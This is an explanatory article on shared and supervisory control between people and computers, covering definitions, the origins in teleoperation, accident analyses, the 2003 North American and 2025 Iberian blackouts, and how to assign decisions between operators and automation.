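# Shared control and supervisory control: dividing decisions between people and computers in complex sociotechnical systems

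## What shared control and supervisory control are

Shared control and supervisory control are two ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. In shared control, the person and the computer work on the task at the same time, and both shape the resulting action or decision. In supervisory control, the computer carries out the task while the person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. Engineers developed both ideas for robot arms in space and under the sea. Surgeons, pilots and drivers now use systems based on these ideas.

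### One lane, four arrangements

Keeping a car in its lane is a simple example of how the arrangements differ. Under manual control, the driver watches the lane markings and turns the wheel without any help from a computer.

In the shared version, a camera detects the lane markings and a motor applies a light torque to the steering wheel whenever the car drifts. The driver keeps her hands on the wheel, feels the torque and can go along with it or resist, and the front wheels respond to the combined effort. Engineers call this haptic shared control because the driver and the computer share control through forces the driver can feel. Carmakers already sell basic versions as hands-on lane-keeping assistance (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*). The other common design is input mixing, in which software combines the driver's steering command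 with the computer's and sends the result to the wheels, so the driver may not feel what the computer added.

In traded control, a person and a computer do the same task at different times. For example, a driver steers along a country road, presses a button on the motorway to let the computer steer, and takes the wheel back at the exit.

Under supervisory control, as on the motorway stretch, the computer steers while the driver, who has chosen the lane and speed, watches the road and dashboard and stands ready to step in. The moment she resumes steering is called the takeover. She may need to take over when the car reaches the automation's operating limits, the conditions its designers built it for, such as readable markings and passable weather. Temporary yellow lines painted across the old white ones at roadworks may exceed those limits. The driver's time margin runs from the first sign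 that the car needs her, such as a row of cones, to the last moment at which turning the wheel still helps. If her mind has been elsewhere for twenty minutes, she may need the whole margin to work out what the traffic around her is doing. She is then out of the loop, meaning that she has stopped following the task closely enough to take it over well. She also needs final authority, which means both the right to overrule the computer and the practical ability to do so. She would lack that ability if the steering motor were too strong for her to turn the wheel against it.

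Motorway traffic is a complex sociotechnical system, in which people, organisations and technology work together, with many interacting parts and uncertain information. Dense traffic is also tightly coupled, meaning that a swerve in one lane quickly and unavoidably changes what the neighbouring cars must do. Some events are unanticipated disturbances, which the designers did not foresee and wrote no procedure for. Engineers often rank arrangements by level of automation, on a scale from the person deciding everything to the computer deciding everything, but this scale gives little information about whether the two act together or take turns. That difference matters a great deal when something goes wrong on the motorway, because it affects how much the driver already knows when she has to act.

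### Where the ideas came from

Supervisory control began as a way to manipulate objects from a distance. From about 1945, operators handled radioactive material by standing outside a sealed cell and working an arm inside it through a mechanical linkage. This would not work on the moon, because both the commands and the pictures that show their effect are delayed. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a computer-controlled unit "capable of making limited decisions of its own but supervised from home base". Their companion conference paper, *Supervisory control of manipulation* (1967), dealt with design concepts for such a system. The proposal called for only partial autonomy. As Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) summarise it in *A topology of shared control systems*, the machine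 had only to reach some goals independently, while the human supervisor set the intermediate ones.

Supervisory control takes its name from the workplace. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan compares it to a human supervisor directing and monitoring a human subordinate, and adds that the subordinate need not be far away. Delay was one reason to delegate. Another was that a robot arm about to hit something or drop what it holds must react faster than a distant operator can.

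A laboratory arm at MIT in the late 1970s illustrates delegation in practice. The operator wrote a short program, mostly by pressing dedicated buttons, for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and tugged. If the tug met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, returned and started again. Otherwise, the nut was free. The operator had set the goal, the sequence and the force threshold in advance, leaving the computer to determine after each half turn whether the nut was free. The operator could take back control of the arm by pulling on the control stick.

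Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguished sharing control from trading it, a distinction on which most later work relies. A teleoperator is a machine that extends a person's sensing and handling to a distant place. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times.

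The phrase "shared control" was already a few years old by then. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace it to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where engineers built systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the intended task and took suitable control actions. Researchers at the time classed shared and traded control as kinds of supervisory control, but that classification has largely fallen out of use. The handbook chapter *Telerobotics* (2016) puts direct manual control at one end of a spectrum and supervisory control at the other, and scales of automation tend to place shared control between the two.

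The phrase "shared control" became much more common after 2000, but its meaning remained unsettled. Abbink and colleagues searched the full text of the IEEE engineering library for the phrase and found 348 publications from 1966 to 1999 and 2,078 from 2000 to 2016.

### The dispute over what counts as sharing

In 1989 Sheridan used the term "shared control" differently, to mean that a person supervises some variables and directly controls others. An example would be a driver who steers while the computer holds the speed. Abbink and colleagues object that the definition leaves unclear which variables it refers to.

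Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, includes this case as one of three: extension, relief and partitioning. In extension, one party adds to the other's capability. Power steering does this for a driver, and a pilot does it for an autopilot by adding force when its manoeuvre seems too weak. In relief, the computer reduces the person's burden; his example is the lane-keeping torque described above. In partitioning, the person and the computer take complementary parts of a function, such as steering and speed.

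Other definitions divide the work by level but differ on who handles which level. Among those that Abbink and colleagues collect, one has the robot handle low-level functions while the person keeps high-level control. In another, the person keeps access to the low-level forces and motions while the remote system controls some aspects of the task. A third, from Endsley and Kaber, concerns decisions. The person and the computer both generate options, the person selects one, and both carry it out.

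Using the term "shared control" loosely does the most harm when it is applied to partitioning. If the driver steers and the computer manages the speed, each variable has one controller. The driver can't feel through the steering wheel what the speed controller is about to do, or correct it directly by turning the wheel. The two therefore lack whatever protection comes from working on the same action, although the term suggests they have it.

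Abbink and colleagues therefore propose a narrower definition. In shared control, "human(s) and robot(s) are interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle" on a dynamic task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. They use "robot" for any machine with a degree of intelligence and autonomy that acts physically on its surroundings, so a car with steering assistance counts. A perception-action cycle is the loop of sensing a situation, acting on it and sensing the result. "Congruently" requires both parties to be in the loop at the same time.

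That condition rules out traded control. A driver who stops controlling the car and resumes later is not sharing control in the meantime, even if it is vital that she resumes. De Winter and colleagues complain that even human factors experts call almost any arrangement "shared" if the automation is imperfect and the person has an important role. Many of those arrangements are traded control, in which a person monitors while the automation does the work.

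Warnings and decision aids fall outside the definition for another reason. A lane-departure buzzer supports only the perception half of the cycle, because it helps drivers perceive something but leaves them to decide and act. The same reasoning excludes a program that recommends a drug dose for a doctor to accept or reject. However much the program matters to the patient, it only gives advice, and the risks of advice (people ignore it, or follow it without thinking) differ from those of two parties operating one control. Shared control can include decisions, though. Abbink and colleagues count a wheelchair that responds to brain signals, where user and chair both contribute to the choice to turn at the next suitable place, provided the chair announces its choice early enough for the user to overrule it.

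Stability systems do not meet the remaining condition, that either party could do the task alone. Some military aircraft are aerodynamically unstable, and a computer makes rapid corrections that no pilot could make. The pilot and computer work at the same time, but de Winter and colleagues point out that they are not sharing the same task, because the aircraft cannot fly if the computer fails. The condition also matters in practice, because a person who could never do a task alone cannot catch the computer's mistakes in it.

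This last boundary is less clear than the others. Abbink and colleagues count as shared control exoskeletons and robotic prostheses, which let people exceed their physical limits. They also include an experimental surgical robot that moves its instruments in time with a beating heart, so that the surgeon can operate on a still image. A surgeon probably could not follow the heartbeat unaided, since the robot is meant to replace the stabilisers that otherwise hold the heart in place. So the robot seems to fit the definition only if "under ideal circumstances" is read very loosely. It also does not continuously show the surgeon what it is adding, which is hard to reconcile with Abbink and colleagues' design rule that each party should directly perceive how the other shapes its intent.

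Not all researchers use the narrow definition of shared control. Hagenow and colleagues use "shared control" and "shared autonomy", a term from the 1990s, interchangeably because they expect both to remain popular and because the two overlap in practice. Of the 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 that they reviewed under those names, they classified 14 as supervisory control and 12 as traded control. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term "shared control" alone whether the person and computer act on the same thing at the same moment. If they do not, evidence about haptic steering wheels will not apply to the system.

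### Supervising and trading

Traded and supervised steering looked much alike on the motorway, and the two kinds of control do overlap. De Winter and colleagues describe traded control as an arrangement in which the operator delegates tasks, supervises the automation and occasionally resumes manual control. An early evaluation of a remote arm, also titled *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, describes supervisory control as control that a person and a computer trade. Some researchers treat trading as part of supervising, while others treat supervising as a special form of trading.

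Supervising is what the person does while the computer performs the task, and trading control means passing the task from one to the other. A supervisor trades control by taking over the task or handing it back. This distinction is more useful than deciding whether one term includes the other.

Much of a supervisor's work involves no trade of control. A driver who raises the set speed changes the computer's goal but remains a supervisor. The surgical robot ROBODOC mills a patient's bone to fit an implant while the surgeon watches, and the surgeon can abort the milling without taking up the tool. Control can also be traded without a supervisor. In automatic emergency braking, the computer overrides a person who is driving to stop the car, and nobody was supervising the computer beforehand.

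For every trade, Inagaki asks when the task should change hands, who should receive it, and who makes that decision. The trigger may be the press of a button, arrival at a set location, a measurement suggesting that the driver is distracted, or a failure of the automation. For example, adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, can suddenly lose track of that vehicle in a sharp bend. The driver then has only as much time to take over as the bend allows, whereas a driver who chose the moment of the handover has had time to prepare.

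### Three layers of one task

A driver has several tasks, which Abbink and colleagues sort into three layers that driving researchers have long used. The strategic layer is planning, such as choosing a route or recognising that the junction ahead will require stopping and turning. The tactical layer is the choice of manoeuvres, such as when to change lane and how much distance to keep. The operational layer is continuous control, which includes holding the lane and the gap. Each layer sets goals for the one below it. For example, the destination determines the route, the route requires the driver to merge at the next junction, and merging requires her to match a speed. In aviation, the same three layers are called navigation, guidance and control.

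On each layer, the person can do the work, leave it to the computer, trade it back and forth with the computer, or share it, and the choice on one layer does not determine the choice on another. For example, a driver can combine three of these arrangements within the same minute. On the strategic layer, she supervises navigation software that plans the route and revises it around a traffic jam, glancing at the map and rejecting a detour she dislikes. On the tactical layer, she works manually, deciding for herself when to change lanes. On the operational layer, she shares the steering with a wheel that pushes gently back when she drifts.

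A single layer can also combine shared and traded control. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver who has haptic steering and switches on adaptive cruise control. She shares control of the steering with the car and trades control of the speed. If the car has a gas pedal that pushes back against her foot instead of adaptive cruise control, she shares control of both.

Two orthopaedic robots show the difference more clearly. With ROBODOC, the surgeon selects the implant and its placement from scans taken before the operation, then supervises while the robot mills the bone on its own. With the RIO, the surgeon also works from a plan but shares control of the cutting. She moves the cutting arm herself and feels resistance only when the tool starts to leave the planned region. The term "surgical robot" covers both machines, so it gives little indication of what the surgeon will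 be doing if the plan turns out to be wrong.

A decision on one layer can also cause problems on the layers below it. Suppose the driver, acting as a supervisor on the strategic layer, has plenty of time to consider a detour and accepts one onto a road with no lane markings. On the operational layer, the steering computer is then outside its operating limits, and she may have very little time to respond. A description of who controls what therefore has to name the task and the layer, and trace how goals set on higher layers affect the lower ones.

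The comparison below is for one task on one layer.

| | Shared control | Supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | Both, as the task unfolds. | The person proposes the goal, and the computer generates the steps towards it. |
| Who selects? | Neither alone. The outcome combines both contributions, in proportions that depend on the design and, with haptic control, on how hard each side pushes. | The computer, within the goal and limits that the person has set. The person can change the goal or stop the work. |
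| Who acts? | Both at once. | The computer, until a takeover. |
| Who notices errors? | Either can. With haptic control the person feels the computer's contribution directly. Input mixing can hide it. | Mainly the person, by watching the displays and the results. The computer can call for help only if it detects that it has reached its operating limits. |
| How often is the person involved? | Continuously. | At intervals: to set goals, to check and to intervene. |

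## Describing a complex sociotechnical system and what its features do to oversight

Lane keeping involves one car, one steering wheel and a road the driver can see. The operators of a power grid or a chemical plant deal with thousands of parts, most of them out of sight and some controlled by other people or companies. To correct a computer's mistake in such a system, an overseer (someone who supervises the computer or shares control with it) needs time, a view of the process, knowledge of how it works and the authority to change it. Accident records give a first idea of which of these four things overseers lack.

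### What operators lacked in early accidents

In the 1960s a group at Denmark's Risø laboratory, led by the engineer Jens Rasmussen, studied how to make nuclear reactor equipment reliable. The group learned to design extremely reliable hardware, but accidents still happened (Naikar, 2011, *Cognitive Work Analysis*). To find out why, Rasmussen reviewed 29 serious nuclear accidents from 1959 to 1965 and about a hundred air accidents (Rasmussen, 1969, *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*). Fifteen of the nuclear accidents happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants and five in shielded cells for handling radioactive material.

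Human error started roughly three quarters of the nuclear accidents. Simple slips, such as operating the wrong switch, mattered in only three accidents, presumably because designers had foreseen them. Most of the accidents began during unusual work, such as a first start-up, an experiment or maintenance. Only about five began during routine operation, and technical failures started all of those. Rasmussen attributed the majority of the air accidents to people in complex, non-routine situations, typically a landing in bad weather, but he gave no fraction. Naikar's summary nevertheless applies the three-quarters figure to both groups.

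Events moved too fast for the operators in very few of the nuclear cases. Rasmussen judged that in nearly all of the cases, the operators could have chosen and carried out a suitable action if they had known the actual state of the plant. A typical reactor accident began when a crew left the plant in an unsafe state after repairs or tests. The operator at the console then missed the problem because the displays showed too little or because he misread or distrusted them. Rasmussen compared the operator to the astronomer Lalande, who in 1795 noticed that a "star" had moved between two nights. Lalande assumed he had made a mistake, crossed out the first observation and so failed to discover Neptune.

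Rasmussen's remedy was to show operators the plant's current state together with information about how the plant is built and how it behaves, which they do not need on an ordinary day. He favoured graphic displays that show how readings relate to one another, because an operator facing an unforeseen event has no procedure to follow and must reason from the physics of the plant.

Rasmussen called his reading of the 29 cases subjective, and a collection of accidents leaves out the times an operator noticed a problem and fixed it. In a British reporting scheme that also logged minor faults, the human share was only 10%. So the three-quarters figure does not measure how unreliable operators are. The finding that they rarely knew the state of the plant is more useful, because designers can address it.

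### Eleven features and what each one takes

Kim Vicente, a Canadian engineer who developed Rasmussen's ideas, listed eleven features of complex sociotechnical systems in his 1999 book *Cognitive Work Analysis*. *Factors influencing initial implementation of an online community-based exercise intervention with adults* (Jiancaro, Bayoumi and colleagues, 2023) sets out the list and applies it to an exercise programme for 33 people living with HIV. A system does not need all eleven features to count as complex. If an online exercise programme qualifies, the label alone is little guide to how dangerous a system is, so it is more useful to ask how strong each feature is and how it limits the overseer.

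The list does not separate supervisors from people who share control. The comparisons below are inferred from how the two arrangements work, not measured. The two orthopaedic robots are useful to compare because one surgeon watches a robot mill the bone, while the other guides the cutting arm herself.

Two of the features mainly limit what the overseer knows. In a *large problem space*, more elements and forces can matter than anyone can keep in mind. This is harder for a supervisor, who answers for the whole task, including conditions she has never met, than for a surgeon who has to judge the cut in front of her. Unanticipated *disturbances* leave the overseer with less time as well as less knowledge, because she has to invent a response. A supervisor again has more to catch up on than a person sharing control, who is already acting. However, the computer sharing control may push the wrong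 way, as when a steering motor follows the old white lines at roadworks.

Three more features make it harder to see what the process is doing. *Mediated interaction* means that people cannot perceive important properties directly and depend on instruments, as everyone does with voltage. This is worse for a supervising surgeon, who has only the displays, than for a surgeon who shares control and can also feel the robot's arm. *Uncertain data* means that the instruments can drift or fail, which affects both surgeons about equally. If the robot has the bone's position wrong by three millimetres, the supervising surgeon may watch a smooth cut in the wrong place, while the surgeon sharing control feels resistance in the wrong place, which could mislead or alert her. *Automation* hurts supervisors more, because their attention drifts and they get little practice at the task they may have to take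 over.

*Dynamics*, the tendency of a process to change while people are still thinking about it, reduces the time available for oversight. Fast changes are harder for a supervisor, who must first work out what is happening. Long delays are harder for a person sharing control, because someone who corrects continuously using old information tends to overshoot. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervision for work on the moon because of delay. *Coupling* also reduces the time available, since a change can spread before anyone has traced it. This is usually worse for the supervisor, but a person sharing control who is concentrating on one control may miss trouble that surfaces elsewhere. *Hazard* prevents people from learning by trial and error, and may leave only moments to reverse a mistake. A person sharing control can resist a bad action while it is happening, whereas a supervisor often sees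 it only afterwards.

The remaining features affect authority. *Social work* means that many people must cooperate, so an overseer may need someone else's information or consent before acting. *Differing perspectives* means that these people want different things. A hospital manager may want shorter operations when the surgeon wants another check. Both features affect the supervisor more, because a supervisor's main job is setting goals that others can contest, whereas a surgeon with her hand on the arm can stop pushing without anyone's permission. *Distribution* spreads people and equipment over a distance and often over several owners, so an overseer loses sight of the work as well as authority over it. This affects a sharing partner more, because the partner depends on immediate feedback.

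Most of the features therefore hinder a supervisor more than they hinder someone who shares control with the computer. This doesn't make sharing the better choice in a complex system, although some researchers argue that complex work needs closer collaboration between people and computers. Large and distant systems leave few places where a person and a computer could handle one control together, so organisations end up relying on supervision where it is hardest to do well.

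### How fast the possibilities multiply

Suppose a plant has 30 parts, each of which can be working, degraded or failed. The完 plant then has 3³⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. A person who looked at one state per second would need about six and a half million years to see them all. The parts also form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, each a possible interaction, and spending a minute on each would take more than seven hours.

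In 2003, engineers modelled the power grid of eastern North America with over 40,000 substation connection points, 55,000 lines and transformers, and more than 6,000 generators. The generators alone form about 18 million pairs. Designers don't have to consider all of these, since most combinations never occur and most pairs hardly affect each other. But nobody can know in advance exactly which ones will matter, so designers can't write a procedure for every state.

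W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, drew a general limit from this kind of counting in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety concerns a regulator, meaning anything that tries to keep a system in an acceptable condition. Variety is the number of different states that an observer can distinguish. If V_D is the variety of the disturbances, V_R that of the regulator's responses and V_O that of the outcomes, then

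V_O ≥ V_D / V_R

provided that one response never gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. With twelve disturbances and three responses, at least four different outcomes remain, even if only one of them is acceptable.

A supervisor with only a stop button can either stop the machine or let it run. That may be enough for a bone-milling robot, because surgeons can usually leave a stopped tool where it is. But a stop button is useless on an aircraft, and a stopped robotaxi can block a junction, as happened in San Francisco. By Ashby's reasoning, a supervisor also needs ways to change the computer's goals, tighten its limits or run part of the task by hand. A person who shares control with the computer can vary her response continuously, but only on the control she shares.

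One objection is that the condition attached to the formula often fails. A thermostat copes with open windows, cold nights and empty rooms all by turning on the heating, because it responds to the temperature and ignores the cause. Ashby's answer was that a regulator that waits for an error can never be perfect, since some error has to occur before it responds. This hardly matters in a house that cools slowly, but it matters a great deal in a system that can collapse within a minute. A second objection is that variety depends on which states the observer chooses to distinguish, so nobody can calculate it for a real hospital. That seems right, so the law is more useful for spotting an obvious shortage of responses than for calculating how many an overseer needs.

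Grid operators follow a rule that spares them from checking every possible state. They must keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single element, and after a loss they have 30 minutes to prepare for the next one. The rule protects the grid only if somebody keeps checking, but it leaves far fewer cases to check. In the 30-part plant, there would be 30 possible losses to check instead of 2 × 10¹⁴ states.

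### Perrow's argument that some accidents are normal

The American sociologist Charles Perrow began his analysis with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he described systems by two properties. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled when it has so little slack that people cannot pause the process or substitute a different part. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody can stop in time. He called such accidents normal, even though they may be rare, because they follow from how the system is built.

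Overseeing an interactively complex system requires people close to the process who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires immediate, rehearsed responses under central control. An organisation can't easily demand both of the same operator. Adding safety devices may not help either, since each is another part that can interact with the rest.

Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, answered Perrow by studying organisations that ran hazardous systems for years with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. These organisations follow a strict hierarchy in routine work but let whoever has the relevant knowledge take charge under pressure. On a carrier deck, even a junior sailor can suspend flight operations. Scott Sagan examined near misses with American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993)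 and found more support for Perrow than for the Berkeley group. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, objected that Perrow offered no clear way to measure complexity or coupling. He also argued that most serious accidents have ordinary causes, such as poor management and ignored warnings.

### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003 an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The problems began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose operators supervised their part of the grid through a computer system. Nobody can watch every line and generator at once, so the operators relied on the computer to sound an alarm when a device failed or a measurement went outside its limits.

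Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software stalled. FirstEnergy had no alarm to report this failure, so the lack of alarms looked normal to the operators. Valid measurements were still coming in, but the operators would have had to search one screen after another by hand to find a problem. Some of the paper charts on the control room wall kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines. Mediated interaction, automation and uncertain data all contributed to the operators losing track of the grid's condition without knowing it.

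Poor communication among the company's staff made this worse. When the main server failed at 14:41, a backup took over its programs, including the stalled alarm software, and then failed too at 14:54. Both servers automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the control room. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server, saw that all the expected programs were running and believed they had solved the problem. The alarms were still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether the alarms were working.

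Other organisations had information that FirstEnergy's operators lacked. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called them at 14:32 about a FirstEnergy line that had briefly disconnected. The operators had no record of the disconnection, and through the afternoon they discounted such reports because the reports seemed to contradict their own information, which was out of date.

MISO, the regional coordinator that was supposed to watch over several utilities, used software that estimates the condition of the whole grid from measurements. At 14:02 a tree contact disconnected a line near Dayton. MISO did not receive live data from that line, so its software could not match the model to the measurements. The loss of the line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy, but the two were coupled through information, because the loss helped to keep MISO from fully recognising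 FirstEnergy's condition until 16:04.

Authority was also divided. FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO the necessary authority over it, although the Task Force held that MISO should have issued instructions anyway. MISO and PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, had no joint procedure for problems near their common border. AEP could see part of the problem but did not run FirstEnergy's grid, and FirstEnergy, which could have acted, did not know that it needed to.

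Just before 15:05, the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then a major FirstEnergy line touched a tree and disconnected. The grid no longer met the single-loss rule, but FirstEnergy did not routinely check for this and did not know the line was out. Two more major lines failed within the hour, also because of trees the company had allowed to grow too tall. At 16:05:57, the loss of the Sammis-Star line started the uncontrolled cascade. In the nine seconds after 16:10:36, lines failed across Michigan, and the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid. By 16:12, the blackout area had split into several electrical islands.

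The operators therefore had about an hour to act, from the first FirstEnergy line failure to the loss of Sammis-Star. Their alarms had failed 50 minutes before the first line did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off part of the Cleveland area.

The 2003 blackout partly supports both Perrow and his critics. A software fault, a missing data link near Dayton and overgrown trees combined in a way nobody had planned for, which is what Perrow meant by interactive complexity. But the grid became tightly coupled only in the last few minutes. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the industry reliability council's report, traces the causes to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and calls them preventable. Hopkins's view fits that first hour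 better, since trimming the trees, or one phone call from IT to the control room, might have prevented the blackout.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 left much less time for a phone call. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, describes the blackout as the first caused by excessive voltage.

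Grid operators hold voltage down partly by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it. Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less, so the voltage rose. High voltage then made protective equipment disconnect more plants, which raised the voltage again. The times below come from the panel's briefing and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the 472-page report.

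| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in the grid. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it. |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts start to disconnect in several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. |
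| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France goes. |

Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first large disconnection, and 19 more before the losses near Badajoz. The whole collapse took 84 seconds. According to the final report, as reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (gruizlegal, 2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for only 16 seconds. The European incident classification scheme counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the grid collapsed before the rise could count as one.

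The operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage. At 12:32 about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected. They had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when swings in the grid had pulled the voltage down. Reconnecting each one took a human decision and manual switching, and there was no time for that. The automatic defences worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. Engineers had built them to disconnect customers when generation runs short, not to correct high voltage, which disconnecting customers can push even higher.

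If the count starts at 10:30, when voltage began swinging noticeably, the operators had about two hours, but they needed to use that time to build up reserves before the voltage rise began. Two episodes of oscillation, at 12:03 and 12:19, gave further warning. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from an American electricity research institute, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. It adds that operators' decision-support software typically runs every five or ten minutes, so rapid switching can outpace it, although EPRI did not know which tools the Spanish control room had.

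Two electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and both had a stake in who was blamed. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), maintained that its reactors had worked correctly and that certain generators had failed to provide the voltage control the rules required. The panel found weaknesses on both sides and declined to assign liability. This dispute is an example of differing perspectives, and it matters for oversight because a different person should have acted under each account.

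It is also debatable whether the disturbance was unanticipated. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* explains that high voltage is common on sunny days, when local solar power leaves the transmission lines lightly loaded. EPRG (2026), an energy policy group at Cambridge, states in its slides that the voltage rise was not unexpected. But the people who designed the defence plans, though they knew about high voltage, had not prepared for it to cause a rapid chain of disconnections.

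FirstEnergy's operators had an hour to act but could not see what was happening. In Spain, even a perfect display at 12:32:57 would have shown operators a collapse they had no time to stop by hand. Rasmussen found very few nuclear accidents of that sort, and the better information he proposed would not have been enough in Spain. The panel recommends switching shunt reactors automatically, making generators respond to voltage and showing operators their reserves in real time. But automatic equipment that reacts to every brief fluctuation will switch needlessly, and EPRG notes that engineers build delays into some transformers for that reason. People would still choose the thresholds and decide how much reserve to hold, but hours or months before the emergency.

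### A profile form for your own system

Cognitive work analysis, which grew out of Rasmussen's research, describes a system by the limits within which people can act, not by a list of expected events. Naikar justifies this by pointing out that the limits still apply when something unforeseen happens. She also admits that the full method is hard to learn and that its uses beyond display design lack empirical evaluation. The form below uses this principle and covers Vicente's features in order. It produces no score, and it works best if people from every organisation involved fill it in together.

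The last row requires adding up the time it takes to notice a problem, understand it, get permission and act, and for the action to take effect. If the total exceeds the time margin, more training is unlikely to close the gap, so someone has to slow the process down, prepare earlier or leave that action to a computer.

| Feature | What to write down | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Large problem space | The number of parts and their states, and which single failures somebody checks | Nobody repeats the check after a failure |
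| Social work | Everyone the overseer must tell or ask before acting | IT or maintenance staff can know of a fault without telling the overseer |
| Differing perspectives | Whose goals conflict, and who settles it | The parties would have to settle it during an emergency |
| Distribution | Which parts are elsewhere or belong to someone else | The people who can see a problem cannot order a remedy |
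| Dynamics | The fastest harmful change, and the longest delay before an action shows its effect | Support tools update more slowly than the process changes |
| Hazard | The worst outcome, and how long it stays reversible | Operators have never practised the response |
| Coupling | What else changes within a minute when each main part fails, including data links | One fault can disable both a part and its monitoring |
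| Automation | Everything that acts without a person, and the conditions it was built for | Silence can mean either "all is well" or "the alarm is dead" |
| Uncertain data | The age of each important reading, and an independent way to check it | Operators dismiss outside reports that contradict their screens |
| Mediated interaction | The important properties that nobody can perceive directly | Only one instrument shows them |
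| Disturbances | What the overseer can do when no procedure fits | The only option is to stop, and stopping is not always safe |
| Time margin | The margin for the fastest serious event, and the total time a person needs | The total is longer than the margin |

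## Listing the decisions and settling who has the last word

The next step after profiling the system is to list the decisions, because a job is rarely done entirely by the person or entirely by the computer. In 2009 a US Airways captain lost both engines after take-off from New York and chose to land on the Hudson River rather than at a nearby airport. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, explains that in such an emergency the Airbus's flight computer works out the ideal glide speed and adjusts the pitch, which pilots find hard to hold. The captain decided where to land, while the computer helped to decide, many times a second, how to keep the plane gliding until then.

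### From a job to a list of decisions

A decision is any point at which a person or a program could reasonably have done something else. It should be narrow enough to assign, such as "choose which side of the storm to pass" rather than "keep the flight safe."

Rasmussen's decision ladder, a standard tool of cognitive work analysis, helps analysts find the decisions that people no longer notice they are making. Its steps are noticing that something needs attention, gathering data, identifying the state of the system, weighing the options against a goal, planning an action and carrying it out. Experts skip some of these steps. For example, an air traffic controller who sees two aircraft converging may turn one of them at once, without comparing alternatives. The skipped steps still belong on the list of decisions, because a computer that takes over the job has to do them somehow, and the controller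 has to go back to them when the shortcut fails.

Each entry should record the options, the information the choice depends on, the latest time the choice would still be useful, and what happens by default if nobody decides. People tend to forget the default. In FirstEnergy's control room in 2003, nobody had the job of deciding whether the alarm software was working, so the operators assumed by default that it was.

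### What people and machines do better

The oldest method of assigning decisions is to give each one to the person or the machine, whichever is better at it. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, published a comparison now known as Fitts's list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts, who edited the report. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from particular cases and using judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating a routine, calculating and doing many things at once.

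Parts of the list are out of date. The version Cummings prints lists machines as poor at pattern recognition, but software now does this better than people in many fields. An organisation can fix that by updating the list every year or so.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods mocked the formula "men are better at, machines are better at" in the title of their 2002 paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* They argued that engineers who use such lists assume they can replace a person with a machine and leave everything else as it was. Updating the lists can't fix this problem, because automating a task creates new tasks for the people who remain, and new ways to fail at them.

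*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how crews of the American Patriot air defence missile system in both Gulf wars let it engage ballistic missiles automatically while they monitored it. By Fitts's list this was a sensible assignment, because the missiles approached too fast for manual control, and the system did hit them. It also fired on friendly aircraft after misclassifying them. The crew's job had changed from choosing targets to noticing, within seconds, that the computer had misclassified one. Hawley and colleagues report that designers and managers had no good understanding of what this supervisory job involved.

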